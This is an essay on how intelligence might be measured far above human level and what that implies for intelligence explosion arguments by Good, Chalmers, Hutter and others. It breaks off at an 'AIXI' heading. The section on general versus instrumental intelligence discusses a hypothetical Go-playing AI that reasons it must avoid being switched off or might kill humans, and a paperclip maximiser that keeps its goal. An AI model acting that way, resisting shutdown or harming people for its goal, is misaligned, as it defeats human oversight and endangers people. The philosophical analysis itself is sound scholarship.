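# Measuring the intelligence of superintelligent agents, and what it means for intelligence explosion arguments

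## The argument and the quantity it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones, so that machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level. The end state is usually called superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the most capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. For decades, people discussed it mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. AI companies now discuss it as a practical matter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that they increasingly talk of having one AI system do more and more of the work of building its successor.

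Every version of the argument compares the intelligence of machines with that of people and of other machines. The claim may be that a machine is more intelligent than its designer, far more intelligent, or ten per cent more intelligent. Psychologists have tests that give such comparisons some meaning within the human range, but there is no agreed quantity to compare far above it. Ord calls the problem of measuring intelligence "extremely thorny". Some researchers have proposed averaging performance over all possible tasks, while others use chess ratings or the length of job a machine can finish. Still others model the efficiency of research instead of intelligence. The conclusions an intelligence explosion argument can establish depend a good deal on which of these quantities it uses.

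### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good infers that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage sometimes omit this condition.

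The passage leaves some steps to the reader. One is why the new machine should be better than the old one, which the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first machine, and that machine is a better designer than any person, then it can design a machine better than the best one people can design, and therefore better than itself. The passage also doesn't state what further improvements require. For a third machine to be better than the second, the second must be a better designer than the first, and so on for each later machine. Chalmers later makes this condition an explicit premise.

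Good considered an objection that the computer scientist B. V. Bowden had made on British television in 1962, that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument is conditional and does not specify a date.

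Good never says what makes one machine better than another, and the comparison he needs changes as his argument proceeds. By his definition, an ultraintelligent machine must beat the best human at proof, prose, chess and everything else, so nobody has to weigh one ability against another to check whether a machine qualifies. Calling a new machine "even better" than its designer can require such weighing. The new machine might be better at engineering but worse at languages, and then someone must either weigh the two or decide that only engineering counts. "Explosion" and "far behind" also require a measure of how large the differences in intelligence are and how fast it grows. Chalmers openly states what the argument takes for granted here, namely that intelligence is a real property and that one system can have more of it than another. Good himself measured worth in money. Using an estimate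 that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he valued the machine at a "megakeynes", though he admitted that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

### Three claims under one name

Writers use "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" for at least three different predictions. One is that machines will surpass humans. Another is that they will go from roughly human level to far above it in years rather than centuries. The boldest is that machine intelligence will pass every finite value within a finite time.

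Writers use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" differently, which makes their claims easy to confuse. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reserves "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Faster hardware adds to the confusion, since a machine can run a thousand times faster without being able to work out anything new.

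The milder predictions don't imply the bolder ones. Machines could overtake people by small steps over two centuries, or they could do it within a year and then stall at a limit not far above human level. A quantity that doubles every year is finite at every date, but if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), infinitely many doublings fit into two years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord points out that some kinds of growth fall between these two. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares every year grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and eventually exceeds every exponential, yet it is still finite at every date. Evidence that progress is accelerating, even if the growth is faster than exponential, is therefore not yet evidence of a singularity.

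Hardly anyone defends the literal infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects it; modellers who write down such a curve typically mean that it fits for a while and then stops fitting. Chalmers and Hutter both expect the laws of physics to prevent it. People disagree about whether machines will go far beyond humans and how fast, and both "far" and "fast" depend on some kind of number.

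### What kind of number

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Seven years later its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what measurement is. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that there are several types of measurement, which differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the facts they record.

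On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order carries meaning, so any rescoring that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, differences carry meaning too, and the only permitted changes have the form x′ = ax + b, where a > 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change. A ratio scale also has a true zero, and the only permitted change is multiplication by a positive constant, x′ = ax. Length is measured on a ratio scale, and Hand observes in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (1996) that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units. If one plank is twice as long as another in inches, it is also twice as long in centimetres.

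Suppose three agents appear a year apart, each better than the last, and one examiner scores them 1, 2 and 3. Two other examiners agree on the order but choose different numbers.

| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, then 1 |
| One rescoring | 1 | 10 | 100 | 9, then 90 |
| Another rescoring | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5, then 0.25 |

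Progress is steady in the top row, accelerates in the middle row and slows in the last. If the scale is ordinal, all three rows record the same facts, and no examiner has the true growth curve. Even whether the scores have a ceiling depends on the choice of numbers. If the original scores continue 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without end, replacing each score n with n/(n + 1) preserves their order but keeps every score below 1. An interval scale rules out such changes. It allows 1, 2, 3 to become 5, 7, 9, but not 1, 10, 100, so equal gains remain equal and acceleration is a fact about the agents.

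Even if intelligence can only be measured on an ordinal scale, we can still talk about how fast it increases. We can name landmarks without any scale of intelligence, such as a machine that matches the best human researchers and a later machine that solves problems no human team could solve. We can then count the years between them, because time is already measured on a ratio scale. But the two dates don't give us a curve that we could extend to predict the date of a third landmark.

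Calling one agent "twice as intelligent" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Without a true zero, ratios depend on the scale chosen. For example, a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "Ten per cent more intelligent" also requires a ratio scale, and so does any claim that intelligence grows by a constant percentage a year. Stevens put intelligence tests among the ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and remarked that psychologists had no need to define zero intelligence, which was true for their purposes. Statisticians have since disputed his rules about which averages one may compute, but the point about ratios does not depend on those rules.

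### Why IQ does not extend upward

The most familiar measure of intelligence is the intelligence quotient (IQ), and people have used it to describe machines far smarter than humans. Fortune (2017) reported a speech that year in which Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, forecast that an artificial brain would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, against 100 for the average human. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reports the figure from the same speech as 1,000 times the average human's IQ, which would be 100,000. By 2024, Son was forecasting machines 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person, according to Fortune (2024).

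A modern IQ score expresses a person's rank within a human population. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people and convert the raw results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two people in a hundred score above 130, one in 30,000 above 160, and one in eight billion, roughly the number of people alive, above 195. An IQ of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the mean. As a rank, it would describe the top scorer in a population whose size is a number with more than 94,000 digits. No such population exists, so nothing could make Son's figure of 10,000 more correct than Pressman's 100,000.

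The older definition of IQ doesn't work either. Psychologists once divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. By that definition, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would perform like a typical 1,000-year-old, but nobody lives that long. Tests also have a maximum score, so two machines that answer every question correctly get the same score, however much they differ in ability.

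### Agents, environments and the length of programs

Researchers who want a measure that does not start from human beings usually begin with an agent and an environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds to each one with an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the agent's actions are its moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Formally, an agent is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and returns the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The set-up includes a reward because, as Hutter argues, it seems hard if not impossible to define rationality without a goal. The set-up applies equally well to a person, a chess program or a machine of unknown design because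 it depends only on behaviour, but it assumes that one number can express how well things are going.

A measure that covers many environments needs a weight for each one, and a common choice is to give simple environments more weight. Simplicity can be defined by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million ones is simple, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The length depends on the programming language, known as the reference machine. For any two universal reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x, because a programmer can put an interpreter for one language at the front of a program in the other. This constant hardly matters for very complex objects, but it can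 be arbitrarily large, since for any object someone can design a language in which a single symbol produces it. Which of two short strings is simpler may therefore depend on the choice of machine. No program can compute the complexity of every object, and finding a short program for an object shows only that its complexity is no higher than that program's length.

### Four questions for any measure

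Proposals for the missing quantity differ widely in their mathematics and in how much anyone has tested them. Four questions allow a comparison.

1. What does the measure rank? It may be whole agents, their skill at one game, the speed with which they learn, or the efficiency of the research that produces them. An explosion in one of these need not be an explosion in the others.
2. Is there a ceiling? If no agent can score above some value, the score cannot grow without limit, though it remains open whether agents near the top differ in ways that matter.
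3. What do differences on the scale mean? If only the order carries meaning, "accelerating" and "twice as intelligent" have no content. A gap gains content when it corresponds to something outside the scale, such as hours of work or the chance of winning a game.
4. Can the measure reach above its examiners? Somebody has to set the problems and judge the answers, and an agent far more capable than that person may give answers the person cannot judge.

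## Chalmers's argument without a definition of intelligence

In 2010 Chalmers rewrote Good's argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He then tried to make the argument work without the concept of intelligence. Some people doubt that any single property deserves the name "intelligence", and others doubt that a notion developed for humans applies to machines. Chalmers thought that a narrower ability, such as programming, could replace intelligence in the argument if it had the right properties.

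### From AI to AI++

The argument distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which is Chalmers's term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
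3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is that AI++ will exist within a few centuries. Chalmers chose these periods to be generous. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to build the next system.

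Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people have no obvious way to improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate emulation only copies the same brain more closely. Learning algorithms and ordinary programs, however, usually leave room for improvement.

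Neither premise requires a sophisticated measure of intelligence. An examiner can check whether a machine is AI+ by comparing it with the best humans, task by task. Chalmers stipulates that behaviour alone counts as evidence of intelligence, and that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence. The third premise, Good's intelligence explosion, depends on how much more intelligent one system is than another.

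### How far a human is beyond a mouse

The phrase "as far beyond" compares the gap between a machine and the most intelligent human with the gap between that human and a mouse. An ordinal scale ranks the three but doesn't define the sizes of the gaps between them.

Suppose that an examiner scores the mouse at 1 and the human at 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if the gaps are differences, but at 10,000, about fifty times as high, if they are ratios. Chalmers first describes the steps between machines as differences. Later he suggests treating them as ratios and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, for instance 100. He adds that the multiple must be large enough for something we would reasonably count as superintelligence, so the threshold ultimately depends on an intuitive judgement.

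One could keep Chalmers's comparison with a mouse without using a scale of intelligence. People do algebra, and a mouse cannot even tell that there is a problem to solve. Similarly, AI++ might be a machine that routinely solves kinds of problem that no human can recognise as problems. This makes the conclusion easy enough to understand. But it defines AI++ by what it can do, not by how far it is above humans, so arithmetic can no longer show that a long series of small improvements would produce it.

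### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues for the third premise by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. Chalmers then assumes that a designer significantly more intelligent than its predecessor can create a machine significantly more intelligent than the predecessor could. It follows that AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, AI₂ can create an AI₃ in the same way, and so on until the increases add up to AI++.

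Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that when designers become more intelligent, their skill at designing intelligent systems always rises in proportion. He needs it to hold only for one class of machines, one value of δ and, say, the first hundred generations.

To see why the argument needs such an assumption, suppose that a machine at level 100 builds one at 110, which builds one at 115, which builds one at 117.5, with each gain half the one before. After n generations the level is 120 − 20/2ⁿ. Every machine builds one more intelligent than itself, as Good's argument requires, but none ever reaches 120. Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns has gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. If we apply each percentage to the current level instead of the starting level, the limit rises only to about 121.4.

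The thesis itself has two readings, depending on whether δ is a difference or a ratio.

| Rule for the next machine | Levels | Generations to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each gain is half the last | 100, 110, 115, 117.5 | Never |
| Each gain equals the last | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 990 |
| Each gain is 10 per cent of the current level | 100, 110, 121, 133.1 | 49 |

Equal gains are enough to pass every level eventually, so the argument can work without growth by a constant percentage. But at one generation a year, a hundredfold increase takes 990 years with equal gains, compared with 49 years with percentage gains, which is roughly Chalmers's "within decades". Chalmers expects faster hardware to shorten the generations, but that is a separate assumption.

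Shrinking gains do not always defeat the argument either, so a sceptic who appeals to diminishing returns has to say how fast they diminish. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the thesis as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and borrowed a number, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. With k below 1, the reaction levels off. If k is instead the ratio of each gain in intelligence to the previous one, and the first gain is 10, the gains add up to 10/(1 − k). Halving the gain each time gives a total of 20, but with a k of 0.99 the total is 1,000, and the machines level off just under 1,100, about eleven times their starting level.

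This arithmetic assumes that the scores measure amounts of intelligence and not just rank. Suppose a second examiner replaces each score s in the halving series with 20/(120 − s). The levels 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 become 1, 2, 4 and 8. The machines and their order are unchanged, but their measured intelligence now doubles with every generation, so the proportionality thesis is true of them. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, there is no fact about whether the thesis holds.

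Chalmers acknowledged that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. This rules out perverse measures, but people formed those intuitions by comparing humans with each other and with animals, so they may have no firm view about whether the increase in intelligence from one superhuman machine to the next is larger than the previous increase.

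The choice of scale does not affect which machines the series produces. The halving series never reaches level 130, even if a machine at that level is possible. The second examiner's formula would give that machine a score of −2, below all the machines it surpasses, so the formula is usable only for machines below 120. Intelligence can therefore grow without limit on the second examiner's scale even if a better machine is possible that the series never produces.

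### Evidence for the thesis, and three obstacles

Chalmers offers little evidence that returns stay proportionate. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, who he says had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human but designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing of importance.

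Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and attacks the assumptions about growth, largely on economic grounds. The published version also criticizes the Turing example. The example is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is little evidence of whether high returns would persist. Thorstad adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. That last doubt seems to me serious, because calling one gap "small" and the other "large" compares a gap between people with a gap between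 their products, and nobody has a scale that covers both.

Chess gives a longer record. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, published a graph of computer chess since the 1980s in which playing strength, measured in chess rating points, rises in almost a straight line for over thirty years. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially over the same period, so returns appear to diminish clearly on this scale. But strength also grows exponentially if we measure it by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because a lead of 100 rating points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of games, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Neither measure tests the thesis directly, since chess programs do not design their successors.

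Chalmers lists three "structural obstacles", or ways in which self-amplification might fail. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Greater intelligence might be possible, but beings at our level might have no way to build it. Or we might manage the first steps and then meet diminishing returns, which he considers the most serious obstacle.

Chalmers argues against a nearby limit on intelligence, saying it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach one. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he estimates that there have been about a hundred billion human minds so far and says that together they fill only "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. That makes it plausible that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show whether a designer can get to them from here. Chalmers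 answers that the space has so many dimensions that small improvements are unlikely to run into a dead end, and that a designer, unlike evolution, can also leap to a promising region some way off. He adds that even if returns do diminish, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

### Programming ability in place of intelligence

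Chalmers removes intelligence from the argument by replacing it with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. People must also be able to create a system with more G than they have. H is a capacity that people care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. In the original argument, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G could instead be programming ability and H some particular reasoning ability.

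In the formal version, a parameter assigns a positive number to every system, and G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying if we can create a system with more G than ourselves and if, for any two systems a and b in the line that starts with us,

G(a) > G(b) implies G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Let AI₀ now be us and AI₁ the best system we can create, and let δ be the ratio of its G to ours. Since AI₁ has δ times our G, it can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times the G of the best system we can create, which is AI₁. Repeating this step gives G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀), and because δ is greater than 1, G passes every finite value.

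The proof is valid, but it requires more of G than Chalmers's definition of measurement guarantees. He says that a parameter measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, and he mentions only in passing that one might also want its degrees to match degrees of the capacity. The inequality compares ratios, which order alone does not determine. If the halving series gives the machines' scores for programming ability, the machine at 100 builds one at 110, which builds one at 115. Since 115/110 is about 1.05, which is less than 110/100, G is not self-amplifying. If the same machines are scored 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, each ratio is 2 and G is self-amplifying. Both sets of scores measure programming ability by Chalmers's definition, so replacing intelligence with programming ability avoids a disputed term but does not solve the problem of scale.

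The link from G to H has a similar gap. Chalmers describes it informally as the requirement that a large enough increase in G always produces some small increase in H. If those small increases can shrink, H might rise forever and stay below 120. His formal definition excludes this, because it requires that for every value of H, however high, there is a value of G beyond which all systems exceed it. This assumes that H has no ceiling, but on an ordinal scale, rescoring can add or remove a ceiling. It still follows that H goes up, but it follows that H "explodes" only if the numbers for H correspond to something outside the scale, such as the hours of human work that a system can replace.

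Observers would also have trouble measuring G′, because it is the best that a system could create and they can see only what it has created, which gives a lower bound. A machine that builds a mediocre successor may be unable to build a better one or may not have tried. Programming ability is easier to test than intelligence in one respect, because people can often run a program and check that it does its job even when they could not have written it. However, Chalmers proposes no test, and such checks become harder as programs take on jobs whose results people cannot judge.

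### Correlations among humans and outside the human range

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, g, for general intelligence, although some critics regard g as a statistical artefact. The pattern among people does not show that a machine far above us in programming would also be far above us in science and politics.

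The evidence for g consists of correlations between the abilities of people, who have similar brains and a fairly narrow range of abilities. Such correlations can disappear when someone changes one of the quantities directly. Taller children know more words than shorter ones because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a drug that made a child grow would not teach the child any words. Similarly, an engineer might make a machine better at programming without affecting whatever it is that links programming to other abilities in people. Chess programs already show how far abilities can separate, since they beat every human player and most of them can do nothing else.

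Chalmers accepts that correlations between capacities in humans need not hold in machines, and he lists "correlation obstacles" as a separate way the argument could fail. For example, programming ability might explode without much change in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He expects a measure of intelligence to correlate better with some capacities, perhaps calculation, than with others, perhaps wisdom. He suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make any explosion interesting, but calls the extent of the correlation a substantive open question.

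In the argument's defence, Chalmers points out that the correlation does not have to hold for every possible machine, only for some type of machine that can keep producing better machines of its own type. This is a much weaker requirement, but the only evidence that a type meets it comes from machines people have already built, and the claim is about far more capable ones. Also, if the quickest way to get better programmers is to build a different type of machine, the designers would have to forgo it for the correlation to be of any use.

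He also points out that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, not with H itself. Better designers may be no happier than worse ones, for example, but they may be better at designing happy systems. This extends the argument to many more capacities, but it changes the conclusion, because happiness would then explode only if the designers chose to make happy systems.

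According to *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post about a discussion of Chalmers's argument, the philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic doubt, that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not explode. If so, progress on one trick need not help with the next, and there may be no single G that improves the process of improvement. Chalmers's scheme allows for this possibility, since it requires only that at least one trick be self-amplifying and that others depend on it. The scheme can't settle whether any trick is like that, because the answer depends on how minds work.

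### The symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper, and Chalmers answered them in 2012. Several of them concerned measurement.

Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be so human-centred that it would distort what it was meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so the conclusion would still be enormously significant. That is a fair answer to Dennett's objection, but it doesn't help if the measure can no longer distinguish between machines, as happens with a test made of human tasks once machines get full marks on all of them.

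The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy are developing too. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to AI+ but not to AI++. He was probably right that this gain falls well short of the distance between a human and a mouse. But IQ scores are based on ranks, so the 190 that an average person would then score by today's norms doesn't measure how far that person is from a mouse or a machine.

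Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, compared minds by the class of problems they can compute. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class. Ordering minds by computational class gives so few levels that all the differences anyone cares about could fall within a single level.

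The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because every step is at least δ. This is correct, but someone must still show that machines can keep taking steps of that size. McDermott (2012) also claims, in an informally stated theorem, that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, that is, unless computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Chalmers answered the doubt about unlimited extension by saying that he needs only a small extension, from AI to AI+, after which he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods.

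Chalmers added that even if humans were close to the limit for algorithms, speed and numbers might take machines most of the way to AI++. He said a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be "many levels beyond us", at least as far as a human is beyond a dog. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier stipulation that speed alone is not intelligence. In reply to Hutter's commentary, he conceded that the boundary between the two is hard to draw, and suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which counts toward intelligence.

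Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, which follows the wording of Good's argument almost line by line. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people would accept that conclusion. Chalmers responds that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, partly because the brain's capacity is limited. A defender of the original argument can reply that machine designers are free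 to change the brain, but would still need evidence that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Another objection is that people who argue from an intelligence explosion to a catastrophe use "intelligence" in two different senses. Their first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Their second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They conclude that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but argue that each uses a different sense of intelligence. The first premise is about general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities in a higher degree. The second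 is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. One of their examples of the instrumental sense is Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Müller and Cannon imagine a descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't suppose it would ever conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. A real chess program is harmless because it never considers anything beyond the board. A machine that could think beyond the game, about power supplies and opponents, could also think about its goals, as an adult does when letting a child win. They doubt that any one notion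 of intelligence is both broad enough to make the machine dangerous and narrow enough to keep it from reconsidering its goals. But they accept that powerful instrumental systems could cause great damage if people design or use them badly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because it is hard to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would need a criterion for comparing the two goals, and its criterion is the number of paperclips. Changing goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would keep its goal even after reflecting on it competently.

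Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. Any superintelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but the more intelligent the machine is, the less likely it is to conclude that this is true. For a machine that cares only about Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them would make it win fewer games. If killing them would not have that effect, the machine will rightly reject the statement. Häggström concedes that much of this reasoning would fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and act on. He doubts that such truths exist but does not rule them out.

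Chalmers's argument for AI++ has no premise about goals, so Müller and Cannon's charge does not apply to it directly. In his terms, they and Häggström disagree about a correlation. All three expect that a machine that is good enough at everything else will be able to think about its goals. Müller and Cannon see no good reason to suppose that it would never revise them, while Häggström expects it to do so rarely, mainly when a change would serve the goals it already has. Measuring a machine's design ability could not show which of these views is right.

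In a footnote, Häggström treats intelligence as having many dimensions and says an agent becomes more intelligent when it improves on at least one of them and gets worse on none. By this rule, a machine that meets Good's definition of ultraintelligence is clearly more intelligent than any human. But if a new machine is better than its designer at engineering and worse at languages, the rule does not rank them. Nor does it measure by how much one agent exceeds another, so we cannot use it to say that one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, or as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse.

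## The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a way to rank agents whose strengths differ. Their measure averages an agent's performance over all the environments a computer could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It requires no human test-takers or list of important skills, so in principle it applies to an insect, a person or a machine far above the human level. The measure depends on the choice of reference machine, and much of the debate since 2007 has been about that choice.

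### The formula

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then replaced each part of the definition with a mathematical term. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ in a very large set. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, in bits, on the chosen reference machine.

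The Legg–Hutter measure uses rewards to convey goals, because an examiner cannot assume that an unknown machine understands instructions. The environment signals to the agent what counts as success by rewarding it, as a trainer does with a dog.

When agents are compared by total reward, their ranking can depend on when the totals are taken. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after 640 rounds. If the game never ends, both totals are infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per round, but this factor determines how far ahead an agent should plan. A factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 rounds, and for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted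 a single definition with no such factor to choose, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late success count.

Subject to that condition, the set contains every computable environment, meaning one where a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Environments may involve chance. The set is infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity.

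Legg and Hutter chose the weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be wrong on an IQ test. In the measure, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The programs are written in a format where none is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1 and every score lies between 0 and 1.

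An intelligent choice sometimes turns out badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. The player wins each note by saying yes, and an intelligent player learns this before the 13th note. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the 13th note, so a less intelligent player who hasn't learned to say yes may survive. The measure still favours the intelligent player, because the same game without the shooting has a shorter program and therefore a larger weight.

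The formula doesn't refer to people, and Legg and Hutter call the measure "in no way anthropocentric". Unlike an IQ score, an agent's score doesn't depend on how others perform. It also doesn't depend on how fast the agent computes, so a speed explosion would not change it.

Simple agents rank as one would expect. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue fails in almost all the others. A crude learner does better. It keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. Versions that remember or plan one step further score higher still. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought some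 learning algorithms might not be far behind. We therefore don't know where on this scale an intelligence explosion that starts "from the human level" would begin.

### AIXI

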